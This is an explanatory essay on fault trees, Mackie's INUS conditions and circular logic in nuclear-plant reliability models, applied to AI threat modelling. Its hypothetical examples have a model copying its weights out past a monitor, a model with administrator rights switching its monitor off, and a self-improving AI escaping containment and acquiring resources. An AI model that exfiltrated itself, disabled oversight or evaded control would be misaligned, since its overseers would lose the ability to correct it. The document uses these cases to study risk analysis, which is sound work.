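# Feedback Loops in AI Threat Scenarios and the Limits of Fault Trees

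## Fault trees, INUS conditions and feedback loops

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways in which one unwanted outcome can come about. An engineer writes the outcome at the top, works out what could cause it directly, does the same for each of those causes, and stops on reaching events simple enough to take as given. Bell Labs introduced the method around 1960 to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers. NASA came to it late. As Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, tell the story, an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back that the agency gave up on quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Nicoletti and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, now list the US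 aviation and nuclear regulators among the bodies that require fault trees. (Ruijters and Stoelinga put the aviation regulator's position more mildly: its handbook names fault trees as one tool among several.)

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have begun to use fault trees, but many of their scenarios contain feedback loops, in which a change in one thing has effects that eventually act back on that thing. A fault tree can't represent such a loop because it allows no event to be among its own causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists dynamic feedback loops among the things that traditional risk methods handle badly. It also reports no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which class of AI risk.

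### A fault tree for one AI threat

A fault tree has an outcome at the top, called the top event, and simple events at the bottom, called basic events. Gates connect them. An AND gate's output occurs if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does.

In this example, a developer keeps the weights of a powerful model on its own servers. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The top event is the weights leaving those servers without permission within the coming year. The tree below shows two routes to that event, with invented probabilities.

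```
Weights leave without permission  (OR)
|
|-- Theft by an intruder  (AND)
|     A  intruder obtains an administrator's login    0.05
|     B  alarm on outgoing data stays silent          0.20
|
|-- Escape by the model  (AND)
      C  model tries to copy its weights out          0.02
      D  monitor misses the attempt                   0.25
```

As a formula, the top event is (A AND B) OR (C AND D).

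A cut set is any set of basic events that together bring about the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that is no longer sufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {C, D}. The set {A, B, C} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because {A, B} is sufficient without C. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that the top event of any fault tree is equivalent to an OR over all of its minimal cut sets, so the list of these sets contains everything the tree implies about how the disaster can happen.

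The list also gives the top event's probability. For an AND gate with independent inputs, the probabilities multiply, so theft has probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 and escape 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. For the OR gate, the chance that neither happens is 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.98505, so the top event has probability 0.01495, or about 1.5%. Adding the two routes gives 0.015, a close estimate. Engineers call this shortcut the rare-event approximation, and it is inaccurate when failures are common. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, the probabilities of ten independent minimal cut sets, each 0.1, add up to 1, while the true probability of the top event is 0.65.

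This multiplication assumes that the events are independent, but safeguards often are not. Suppose that the alarm and the monitor both read from the same logging system, which has a 5% chance of failing and disabling both (call that event E). E now belongs under both branches. The minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {C, D}, {A, E} and {C, E}, and the probability of the top event rises to about 1.8%. The effect can be far larger. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion if the failures are independent, but one in a hundred thousand if 1% of failures have a cause that affects every component.

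Fault trees handle shared causes such as E well. E is easy to mistake for a loop because lines run from it to several places in the diagram, but they all lead upwards to the top event and none returns to E.

An analyst who draws the gates also has to decide how the causes combine, which a verbal scenario can leave open. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It gives the branches as a line of text, roughly: convincing fakes AND failed human oversight OR micro-targeting OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Under the usual rules of logic, this means amplification alone is enough to destabilise an election. Touzet and colleagues presumably meant micro-targeting and amplification to combine with the fakes, and a drawn tree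 would have to show that.

### Minimal cut sets and INUS conditions

Philosophers arrived at nearly the same structure by asking what people mean when they call one thing the cause of another. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. On Mackie's account, they mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, and that no other sufficient set was present. They cannot mean that the short circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, or that it was sufficient by itself, since the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot.

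Mackie named such a thing an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient. "Necessary part" is slightly too strong, as Mackie concedes, because some substitute might have done the same job within the set. "Non-redundant" is the safer word. Put formally, an event A counts as an INUS condition of an outcome P exactly when one can find an X and a Y that meet three requirements:

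- "(A and X) or Y" is both necessary and sufficient for P,
- A alone is not sufficient for P, and
- X alone is not sufficient for P.

The stolen login (A) in the tree above fits this definition. Let X be the silent alarm (B) and Y be the escape route (C AND D). Then "(A and X) or Y" is the formula for the top event, so within the tree it is both necessary and sufficient for that event. Neither the login nor the silent alarm is sufficient alone, because {A, B} is a minimal cut set. The same argument works for any member of any minimal cut set, with X as the other members of that set and Y as the remaining minimal cut sets.

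Mackie foresaw two exceptions. If a single basic event is enough to cause the disaster, nothing fills the place of X, and if the tree has only one minimal cut set, nothing fills the place of Y. In such cases he calls the event "at least" an INUS condition. An event that appears in every minimal cut set is still an INUS condition, since Mackie's definition allows it to be a necessary condition of the top event as well. For example, Ruijters and Stoelinga give a tree for a computer system whose failure counts only while someone is using it, so "in use" belongs to every minimal cut set.

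The formula is necessary for the outcome only if the tree includes every route to it. Suppose the tree omits a third route, such as an employee with legitimate access selling the weights. The outcome could then occur without the formula being satisfied, and 1.5% is too low. The stolen login is still an INUS condition, but Y must now include the third route. A fault tree can therefore identify causes correctly and still give the wrong total probability. Jackson and colleagues see this as a serious weakness for AI in particular, because the classical methods assume that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system might fail.

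Mackie's account also applies to investigations after a disaster. An investigator who says that the stolen login caused the leak is claiming that the theft happened, that the alarm stayed silent, and that the other route was not complete, because either the model made no attempt or the monitor caught it. Mackie considered this an important part of the concept of causation, but not all of it.

### Why a fault tree cannot contain a circle

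Ruijters and Stoelinga define a fault tree as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows in which no path of arrows returns to its starting point. The graph must be acyclic because engineers calculate the state of each gate from the states of its inputs, working down to the basic events, whose states are given. If an event feeds its own input, the calculation never ends, because finding the event's state requires already knowing it.

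Control systems often have circular dependencies. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a controller that sends commands to a second system and receives a feedback signal from it. In the Space Shuttle, the two could be the orbiter and its main engine. Each can fail because the other's signal fails. If an analyst draws both dependencies in full, the controller causes its own failure in the model.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, studies a pair of events, each of which can help to cause the other. Put into the terms of the weights scenario, the two events might be R, that the model holds administrator rights, and M, that its monitor is off:

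```
R = r OR (g AND M)
M = m OR (e AND R)
```

Here r means that an engineer has granted the model those rights by mistake, and g that the software has a flaw which gives the model another way to the rights whenever the monitor is off. The monitor might crash by itself (m), and e means that a model with administrator rights would switch it off. The standard way to find the minimal cut sets is to replace each gate by its inputs until only basic events remain. Replacing M in the first line gives

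```
R = r OR (g AND m) OR (g AND e AND R)
```

and R is still there on the right. Replacing it again only brings it back.

Suppose the flaw exists and the model is ready to switch the monitor off (g and e are true), but nobody has made a mistake and the monitor has not crashed (r and m are false). The equations then reduce to R = M and M = R, which hold whether R and M are both false or both true.

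Which answer is correct depends on what happened earlier. If nobody ever made the mistake, the model has no rights and the monitor is running. But suppose an engineer grants the rights by mistake on Monday and withdraws them on Tuesday. On Monday the model switches off the monitor. On Tuesday, because the monitor is off, the flaw gives the model its rights back, and the two conditions then sustain each other. On Tuesday evening the four basic events are the same in both histories, but the outcomes are opposite. An ordinary fault tree computes the top event only from the present state of the basic events, so it can't distinguish the two histories. The problem arises here because the mistake is reversible. Porotsky proves that with irreversible events and only AND and OR gates there is a single answer, and engineers have several methods for breaking such loops.

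A Bayesian network, which gives each event a probability conditional on its direct causes, is also acyclic in its standard form. Jackson and colleagues note that it cannot represent recursive feedback without extensions. Whether Mackie's analysis of causes also excludes cycles is a separate question.

### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops, delay and gain

The circle between the model's rights and the monitor has only two states. Most of what people call feedback involves amounts that rise and fall. For example, a microphone too close to a loudspeaker howls because it picks up a sound, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. This is a reinforcing loop, a circle of causes in which a change comes back as a further change in the same direction.

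The result depends on the loop gain g, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a change. A cough of strength 1 has strength gⁿ after n trips. With a gain of 0.5, it halves on each trip. With a gain of 1.1, it is 117 times as loud after fifty trips. A gain below 1 still amplifies a sound that persists. A steady hum of strength 1 levels off at 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.5 doubles the hum and a gain of 0.9 makes it ten times as strong.

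A loop's delay is the time one trip around it takes. If sound takes a hundredth of a second to go around, fifty trips take half a second, and the audience hears a shriek. With the same gain but a delay of one year, the same growth would take fifty years. The speed of growth is therefore hard to judge from the gain without knowing the delay.

The shriek stops growing when the amplifier reaches full power and the gain falls to 1. Usually a technician hears it before then and turns the volume down, which reduces the noise. This is a balancing loop, in which a change triggers a response that opposes it. A long delay can make a balancing loop swing back and forth around its target, or act only after the damage is done. A technician who reacts two seconds late, for example, may turn the volume too low for anyone to hear the singer, then turn it up again and bring back the shriek.

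### From AI capability to revenue and back

The most important feedback loop for AI threat scenarios is financial. More capable AI systems bring in more revenue, the revenue pays for computing power and staff, and these produce more capable systems. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer calls this loop a flywheel and writes, "The cycle compounds" (Friar, 2026). By Friar's figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, as they would in such a loop. The same growth would also appear if investors paid for the computers and customers followed, so the figures alone do not establish the loop's gain.

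Anthropic's accounts show that the link from revenue to computing power has strengthened. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, so investors' money had to cover the rest. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, it earned $2.08 for every dollar spent.

The delay at this point in the loop is long. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) explains that a company has to plan its infrastructure years ahead, while models and demand change much faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Commitments that large make sense only if the loop continues.

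A shorter feedback loop does not involve customers. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to help optimise the software that serves its models, and the cost of serving them fell by 20%. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to go much further and put AI that improves AI at the core of its business.

Capability, revenue and computing power form a different kind of loop from the one between the model's rights and its monitor. The rights and the monitor are yes-or-no events that depend on each other. Once both have happened, going round the loop again changes nothing, and the analyst's problem is the logical one of deciding which of two consistent answers is true. Capability, revenue and computing power are quantities that change each time round, so the analyst needs to know how much they grow and how fast. A method that handles one kind of loop may be useless for the other.

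A single scenario can contain both. Event C in the tree, the model's attempt to copy itself out, has a probability of 0.02 for the coming year. Next year's model will be more capable, partly because this year's model earned money, so both C and D may need new probabilities. An analyst can enter them, but the tree doesn't show why they changed or how a slower release this year would affect them. Touzet and colleagues show the usual workaround in a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree for the causes of an event to a tree of its consequences. They list "Rapid, recursive self-improvement" among the causes of humans losing control of a powerful AI agent, so one box represents an entire loop.

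### Four views and three questions

Some analysts would break the loop at a suitable point and keep the fault tree, with its cut sets and probabilities. Engineers who use Nancy Leveson's STAMP model, which treats accidents as inadequate control, would instead map who or what controls a process, what actions they use and what feedback they rely on. Growth modellers would simulate the loop directly, with stocks that accumulate, such as computing power, and flows that add to or reduce them. Other researchers think the worst harm may build up gradually with no initiating event, which would leave a fault tree without a distinct failure to trace.

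These views differ on whether unrolling a loop restores everything the fault tree lost because of it. Unrolling replaces the loop's variables with dated copies, each of which depends only on earlier ones. The views also differ on whether methods built around control and feedback find dangers in practice that fault trees miss, and on how strong the loops in AI development are. If a loop's gain is well below 1, correcting a number in an ordinary fault tree may be enough to account for it.

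## Breaking the loop and keeping the fault tree

Reliability engineers encountered circular dependencies long before anyone drew a fault tree for AI, and several groups have published methods for removing them that they describe as exact. These groups treat a loop as a routine modelling problem that the analyst finds and removes by a rule. Nobody has needed to loosen the definition of a fault tree to do this, and *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) still requires the graph to be acyclic.

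### How loops get into nuclear plant models

Most of this work comes from nuclear power, where engineers link the fault trees of many systems to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. They call this probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The systems that protect the core depend on support systems such as electric power, cooling water and compressed air, which also depend on one another. Yang, Han and Jin give the standard example in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*. The service water system needs electricity to run its pumps, and the electric power supply needs service water to keep its equipment from overheating.

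Each system's own tree usually looks fine, and the loop appears only when somebody links the trees. For example, one engineer draws the tree for electric power with "cooling water fails" as an input, and another draws the tree for cooling water with "power fails" as an input.

*Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013), a paper in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research catalogue, describes how engineers broke such loops in the model of the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor. The basic problem was timing. One system needs another to start, and the second later needs the first to keep running. The engineers wrote software to find the loops, worked out where to break each one, and tested every change before adding it to the model. They had to create or alter about seventy links to support systems to break all the loops.

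A fault tree can contain far more loops than that. Jung, Yang and Ha, in *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis*, report 2,650 in the core damage tree for two units of the Ulchin plant in South Korea. A few mutual dependencies can produce a very large number, because every distinct route around the circle counts as a loop. The American standard for such models requires analysts to break loops without significantly overstating or understating the risk, but this requirement does not specify a method.

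### Two systems that need each other

Let X mean that electric power fails and Y that cooling water fails. Engineers write + for OR and · for AND, so the mutual dependence looks like this:

```
X = A + B·Y
Y = C + D·X
```

Here A means that the power system breaks down by itself, and B that its backup cooling is unavailable, so it can't run without the cooling water. Similarly, C means that the pumps break down by themselves, and D that their backup power is unavailable. (These letters have nothing to do with the events in the weights tree.)

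Putting the second equation into the first gives

```
X = A + B·(C + D·X)
  = A + B·C + B·D·X
```

If A + B·C is true, power fails whatever else happens. If A + B·C and B·D are both false, power doesn't fail. The awkward case is the one where A + B·C is false and B·D is true, because the equation then shrinks to X = X, and both answers satisfy it. So the equation has a smallest solution, which counts power as failed only when it must be, and a largest, which counts it as failed whenever it could be:

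```
smallest:  X = A + B·C
largest:   X = A + B·C + B·D
```

The terms A and B·C describe recognisable accidents. In A, the power system breaks down. In B·C, the pumps break down while the power system has no backup cooling. B·D is stranger because both backups are missing but nothing has broken. The power is off because there is no cooling water, and there is no cooling water because the power is off. No outside cause started this loop.

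The choice between the two solutions can matter a lot. Suppose that each breakdown (A or C) has a probability of one in a thousand, that each backup is missing one time in ten, and that these events are independent. The probability that power fails is then about 0.0011 in the smallest solution and about 0.011, ten times as much, in the largest.

Engineers normally keep the smallest solution. Jung and colleagues justify this from the definition of a minimal cut set, whose members must together be enough to make the system fail. When B and D are true and everything else is false, the equation doesn't determine whether the system fails, so {B, D} doesn't qualify. They also show that the algebra alone allows other solutions, because any equation of the form X = a + b·X has the general solution X = a + b·G, where G can be anything.

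Porotsky's proof for irreversible events reaches the same answer by following events through time. If everything works at the start and broken parts stay broken, a condition in these equations stays true once it becomes true. So if A + B·C is false at the end, it was false all along, which means nothing ever knocked out the power and B·D had no failure to sustain. In practice, the analyst writes "false" wherever X appears among its own causes.

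Iteration gets there too. Start by pretending that neither system depends on the other, so that X = A and Y = C, and then feed these into the original equations. The first round gives X = A + B·C and Y = C + D·A. The next gives X = A + B·C + B·D·A, but the last term requires A, which is sufficient by itself, so the term drops out and nothing changes from then on. (Start instead by pretending that both systems have failed, and the same procedure settles on the largest solution.)

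The iteration stops because the events are yes-or-no, so including event A a second time changes nothing. To apply these methods to the loop from AI capability to revenue and computing power, an analyst must first replace its quantities with events like "revenue passes $100 billion", which don't capture how the quantities grow.

### Cutting a loop by hand

For a long time analysts cut each loop where the dependence looked weakest. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a rule for making the cut in their NASA handbook. When one system fails because it doesn't receive a signal from another, the analyst counts only the failures that arise inside the sending system. For two systems, this rule gives the smallest solution.

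Yang and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) tested what hand-cutting does in a bigger model. Their example used simplified fault trees for a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, with five loops among its support systems. They solved it with the iteration described above, with an exact method that KAERI had built into its software, and with the conventional approach, in which the analyst redraws the trees without the loops. The exact method expands the tree from the top down and deletes any path on which a system reappears among its own causes.

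The exact method and the iteration agreed completely. The conventional method produced what Yang and colleagues call "nonsense" cut sets. In one of the correct cut sets, four things happen together:

- a general transient (an ordinary disturbance to the plant's operation) begins,
- the instrument air system fails,
- emergency power fails, and
- the normal power supply has lost its backup for service water.

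The conventional method returned the same set without the instrument air failure, even though that failure makes the accident possible. In the model, service water needs instrument air, and normal power needs service water once the backup is gone. Without the air failure, service water could have stopped only because normal power failed, and normal power would have failed only because service water stopped. This circular dependence is the B·D term again. D is always true here because the model gives service water no backup for normal power.

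A cut set with a missing condition looks more probable than it is, which also distorts the ranking of components. Engineers often rank components by Fussell-Vesely importance, which is roughly the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given failure. In the KAERI example, the hand-cut trees made the service water backup look more important than it was and the power system's own hardware look less important. The size of the distortion means little because the failure rates were assumed, but plants use such rankings to decide which equipment to test.

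Cutting loops by hand can also remove a true cut set. If analysts applied the NASA rule literally to this plant, they would put the internal failures of the service water system into the tree for normal power but leave out instrument air, because air is a further step away. The true cut set would then be missing. Yang and colleagues warn that staff who rely on such a model might take a system out of service for maintenance, believing that nothing else depends on it. They say that whether the conventional method goes wrong depends on the structure of the trees, and that checking the results takes a great deal of work. Jung and Han (2005), in *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops*, suggest that inconsistent cutting by hand could be one of the major sources of uncertainty in fault tree analysis.

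Software handles loops in fault trees well. In *Verification of Fault Tree Analysis Results Particularly in the Logical Loop Problems*, Choi made a test case by feeding the top event of a standard benchmark tree back into one of its lower gates, which put 26 of the 84 gates on loops. The analysis program FTREX found 32,876 minimal cut sets. Choi confirmed that each one causes the top event and stops doing so if any member is removed. Choi then ran a billion random simulations and found no cut sets that FTREX had missed.

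That is strong evidence that the program computes what it is meant to. But Choi's checking procedure also finds the smallest solution, because it starts with every gate set to "not failed", so it can't show that the smallest solution is the right one for the plant.

### Whether the loop is already running

Sometimes it isn't the right one, and Jung and colleagues describe a case. In a station blackout, a plant has lost its AC power and needs its emergency diesel generator. The diesel needs DC power to start. A battery supplies this, or failing that a battery charger, but the charger runs on AC power, which in a blackout only the diesel can provide. With c, d and e standing for other failures, the equation is

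```
diesel fails to start = c + d·(e + battery fails · charger fails)
```

and the charger's failure depends in turn on the diesel's. The usual rule would delete that dependence. A dead battery would then matter only if the charger had also broken down by itself. In reality the charger has no power at the moment when the diesel has to start, so a dead battery removes the DC supply whether or not the charger is in good order. The correct expression is c + d·(e + battery fails), which is the largest solution. Jung and colleagues put loops of this sort in a separate class and tell analysts to fix them by hand before running the software.

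The correct solution depends on the starting state. The smallest solution is correct for systems that were running when the trouble began, because something must stop them before they fail. In a blackout the systems are already off and stay off until something starts them.

In *Availability Analysis of a Loop Structured System*, the reliability analyst Takeshi Matsuoka (2024) makes the starting state an explicit part of the solution. The paper studies a house with a solar panel, a rechargeable battery and a fuel cell. To start the fuel cell, the battery turns a motor, which drives a pump that delivers hydrogen. The hydrogen reacts with oxygen from the air to make electricity. The fuel cell then powers its own motor, and the battery is no longer needed to run it.

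Matsuoka's letters stand for things that work, where the earlier equations dealt in failures. Let x mean that the fuel cell is supplying electricity, and let H, M, P, O and F mean that the hydrogen supply, motor, pump, oxygen supply and cell are in order. Then

```
x = H·M·P·O·F·x
```

If any part is out of order, x is false. If every part is in order, the equation again reduces to x = x. The general solution is

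```
x = H·M·P·O·F·m
```

where m is arbitrary, and no amount of algebra will determine it. Matsuoka fixes it from the physics: m is the state of the battery at the moment of start-up, because that is when the battery had to turn the motor. Imagine two identical fuel cells, each with a full tank and every part sound. One is running because a charged battery started it yesterday, and the other is idle because its battery was flat. A list of which parts work today is the same for both.

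Matsuoka's figures for a nineteen-day schedule show this effect. At sunrise on the ninth day, the fuel cell has an availability of 0.9949. That number includes the chance that the battery was working at dusk on the seventh day, when it started the cell, and that the solar panel was working at sunset on the fifth, when it finished charging the battery. Once the loop is running, failures outside it no longer affect it, so whether the panel works on the ninth day makes no difference to the fuel cell.

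This independence is often the reason for building a loop. *Evaluation of Plant Operational States with the Consideration of Loop Structures* (Matsuoka, 2015) analyses two emergency cooling systems of a boiling water reactor during a blackout and finds that their loop structures play an important role in a severe accident. In an AI threat scenario, the same property is harmful. In the earlier example of the model's rights and its monitor, the rights would count as gone on Tuesday under the usual rule, once the engineer had withdrawn them, even though the loop was still running.

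Static logic can therefore say which loops are able to sustain themselves, but it can't say whether one of them is doing so. Matsuoka supplies the missing fact from outside and still draws a chart without a loop. The chart includes a special element that freezes the battery's state at start-up and passes it on as an ordinary input. (Giving variables dates in this way is also the idea behind unrolling.)

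The claim that the problem is solved therefore holds only for yes-or-no failures that nobody repairs, in systems whose starting state the analyst knows. Even specialists have been more cautious than some of their titles suggest. In *An exact method for solving logical loops in reliability analysis*, Matsuoka (2009) offered a procedure for any loop that simultaneous Boolean equations can describe. In *Reliability Analysis of Logical Loop Structure by using Algebraic Solution*, he later conceded that an exact method already proposed worked only under restricted conditions, and set out a more general one. Yang, Miao and Li, in *A graphical method for breaking logical loops based on multi-tree structure*, still call such loops "a longstanding challenge".

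### Control loops as safeguards

In all of these examples, the failure of one system promotes the failure of the other. In a control loop, a change in one part causes the other to counteract it, which is even harder to represent in static logic. Suppose a crude thermostat turns a heater on exactly when the room is not warm, and the room is warm exactly when the heater is on. If X means that the heater is on, then X = NOT X, which neither "true" nor "false" satisfies. This contradiction doesn't arise with a real thermostat, because the room takes time to warm up and the heater cycles on and off. Porotsky's proof doesn't extend to trees with NOT gates.

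Lapp and Powers (1977), in *Computer-aided Synthesis of Fault-trees*, found a way round this for chemical plants. Their program starts from a digraph, a diagram in which arrows join variables such as temperatures and flows to the variables and events that affect them. The digraph may contain loops, and it records how each influence works normally, how it works after a failure, and which influences apply only under certain conditions. The program deduces a fault tree from the digraph.

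Ju, Chen and Chang (2004), in *Constructing Fault Trees for Advanced Process Control Systems*, explain the classification of faults that they and others use with such digraphs. A disturbance from outside may be small enough for the control loop to cancel, or too large. A part of the loop may fail in a way that itself pushes the variable off target, or it may stick, so that the loop no longer responds to anything. For a heater that warms a liquid with steam, the resulting tree looks roughly like this:

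```
Liquid leaves the heater too hot  (OR)
|
|-- steam surge too large for the controller to correct
|
|-- temperature sensor fails and reads low,
|     so the controller opens the steam valve
|
|-- Small disturbance goes uncorrected  (AND)
      steam pressure rises slightly
      steam valve is stuck
```

This tree has no loops because the analyst now asks how the temperature can go wrong despite the controller, instead of how temperature affects itself. The control loop appears in the tree as a safeguard, which can fail because a disturbance is too large for it to correct, a reading is wrong or a stuck valve disables it. The escape route in the weights tree already has the same structure as the third case, since it requires that the model tries to copy itself out AND the monitor misses the attempt.

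Researchers disagreed about whether the program's trees were correct. Lapp and Powers (1978) said in *The Synthesis of Fault Trees* that their algorithm would deduce the "combinatorially correct" tree, given the digraph models. The dispute centred on the original paper's worked example, a nitric acid cooler. *IEEE Transactions on Reliability*, which had published that paper, carried several pages on the dispute in April 1979. Lambert (1979) defended the use of digraphs but proposed a simpler algorithm for control loops. Lapp and Powers (1979) replied in *Update of Lapp-Powers Fault-Tree Synthesis Algorithm* that their original analysis was correct and that semantic difficulties are hard to avoid.

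Much of the trouble comes from the condition "given the models", because an algorithm can translate a digraph faultlessly and still produce a poor tree if the digraph leaves out something about the plant. Lapp and Powers (1983), writing with a co-author about a power distribution network, had a good answer to part of this problem. They pointed out that drawing the digraph forces the analyst to explicitly examine every action meant to counteract a disturbance, while an analyst who draws a fault tree directly can forget one.

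Timing is harder to put into a digraph. Ju and colleagues study a heater with two nested control loops. A master controller monitors the liquid's temperature and sets a target for the steam flow, and a faster slave controller adjusts the valve to meet that target. They report that the existing rules for turning digraphs into trees often fail on such systems, mainly because a static diagram of causes and effects can't fully capture how a chemical process changes over time. Chang (2003) also found that existing procedures missed some of the ways faults spread through control systems.

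A stuck steam-flow sensor in the nested design shows why. Suppose the sensor sticks at a very high reading. The reading is above the target, so the slave controller closes the valve almost completely and the liquid cools. The master controller responds by raising the target for the steam flow until it exceeds even the false reading. The slave then opens the valve wide, and the liquid overheats. The master lowers the target again, and the temperature may keep swinging between too cold and too hot. A diagram that shows only which variable raises or lowers which omits the difference in speed that produces these swings.

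Ju and colleagues still produce fault trees, but they first run a rough qualitative simulation of how each fault spreads, letting the inner loop settle before the outer one. They then write the accident patterns they find into general-purpose trees. A tree can therefore store what an analyst knows about a control loop, but here that knowledge came from simulation.

To keep the number of cases manageable, they also assume well-tuned controllers, neglect most combinations of failures inside the loop, and exclude any fault that reverses the direction of an influence. Such a fault would turn a balancing loop into a reinforcing one, with the controller adding heat when the liquid is too hot. Ju and colleagues justify the exclusion by saying that inspection before start-up almost always catches these faults. An analyst who applied their trees to the oversight of AI systems would need another reason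 to assume that a correction never acts in the wrong direction.

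## AI threat models that stay acyclic

Nuclear engineers usually discover a loop when they link fault trees drawn by different people, and then have to remove it. Analysts of AI threats seldom have this problem because they draw their trees and networks so that no loop forms. Some turn the loop into a single event, some ask experts for a numerical estimate and trust them to allow for the loop's effects, and others leave the loop out.

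### Self-improvement as a single event

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a scenario with a loop at its centre. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. The seed AI produces a more intelligent AI, which produces a more intelligent one still. This process, which Barrett and Baum call a takeoff, results in a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

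In simplified form, the tree looks like this:

```
Superintelligence causes a catastrophe  (AND)
|
|-- Seed AI takes off and gains a decisive advantage  (AND)
|     takeoff to superintelligence is possible
|     people create a seed AI
|     Containment fails
|       |-- Limits on takeoff fail  (OR)
|       |     fast takeoff: more hardware, better hardware
|       |                   or better software
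|       |     slow takeoff: the same three routes
|       |-- Containment of the superintelligence fails
|
|-- Its actions are unsafe  (AND)
      human attempts to make its goals safe fail
      it does not make its own goals safe
      nothing deters it
```

Self-improvement appears in three places. One box covers whether repeated improvement could reach superintelligence. Another covers whether people create a seed AI, which by definition can improve itself. The improvement process falls under "limits on takeoff fail", where a fast takeoff, unlike a slow one, leaves people no time to intervene. The box for a fast takeoff through better software covers what many writers call an intelligence explosion, and like every other box it is either true or false.

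(The gate under "Containment fails" has no label above because Barrett and Baum describe it in two ways. One sentence joins the two failures with "or", and the next says that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. If the failures were independent and each had a probability of one half, "or" would give 0.75 and "and" 0.25. "And" fits the scenario better, since a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage.)

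Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of them were too uncertain. They still thought the tree could help people see where the main uncertainties lie, which early events to watch for and where an intervention might help. They also argued that a superintelligence catastrophe has much in common with other technological disasters, so analysts could use established methods to study it.

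Representing a takeoff as a box in the tree reduces its speed to either fast or slow. That speed depends on other parts of the tree. Barrett and Baum cite the argument that an early seed AI would take off more slowly because it would have worse hardware and programming languages. A law that delayed the seed AI by ten years would give people longer to design a safe one, but it could also make a fast takeoff more likely. Barrett and Baum discuss this connection between timing and speed in their text, but the boxes have no dates, and anyone who assigned them independent probabilities would leave the connection out.

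The fault tree also omits the number of times the loop repeats. Barrett and Baum divide each way of failing to make the AI's goals safe into failure before takeoff and failure during it, which produces thirty boxes. "During takeoff" could mean ten rounds of self-improvement or a thousand. If each round has a 99% chance of leaving safe goals intact, they survive ten rounds with a probability of 0.90 and a hundred rounds with a probability of 0.37. An expert needs to know how many rounds there will be to assign a single probability to a "during takeoff" box.

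The bow-tie diagram by Touzet and colleagues, which has self-improvement as one cause of losing control, has a similar gap because a bow-tie has no arrow from consequences back to causes. The diagram lists "AI acquires new resources" as one consequence of losing control, and limits on computing power as one barrier against it. An AI that had escaped control might acquire more computing power, get round that barrier and improve itself further.

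A single box for fast takeoff is reasonable if an analyst only needs to know how likely it is. The probability can come from any source, including a separate simulation of the loop. But the analyst can't then use the tree to work out how that probability would change if people slowed one part of the loop.

### How a Bayesian network works

More recent AI risk models tend to use Bayesian networks. Each node is a variable with several possible states, and each arrow runs from a variable to one that it influences. The nodes with arrows leading to a given node are called its parents. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A Bayesian network can therefore record that a cause raises the probability of an effect from 10% to 90%, whereas a fault tree can only record that the cause is sufficient.

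Suppose that T means many criminals use a certain AI phishing tool, and I means its makers keep improving it. Popularity pays for improvement, so the arrow runs from T to I. With invented numbers, let T have a probability of 0.5, and let I have a probability of 0.9 if T is true and 0.1 if it is false. The network multiplies along the arrow:

```
T and I            0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
T but not I        0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
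I but not T        0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
neither            0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
                       total   1.00
```

Improvement presumably also makes the tool more popular. Suppose an analyst adds an arrow from I back to T, with the same 0.9 and 0.1. T no longer has a probability of its own, only one that depends on I, and multiplying the two tables gives

```
T and I            0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
T but not I        0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
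I but not T        0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
neither            0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
                       total   1.64
```

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the rule that makes these networks easy to calculate has broken down. (The usual repair is a dynamic Bayesian network, which gives the variables dates.)

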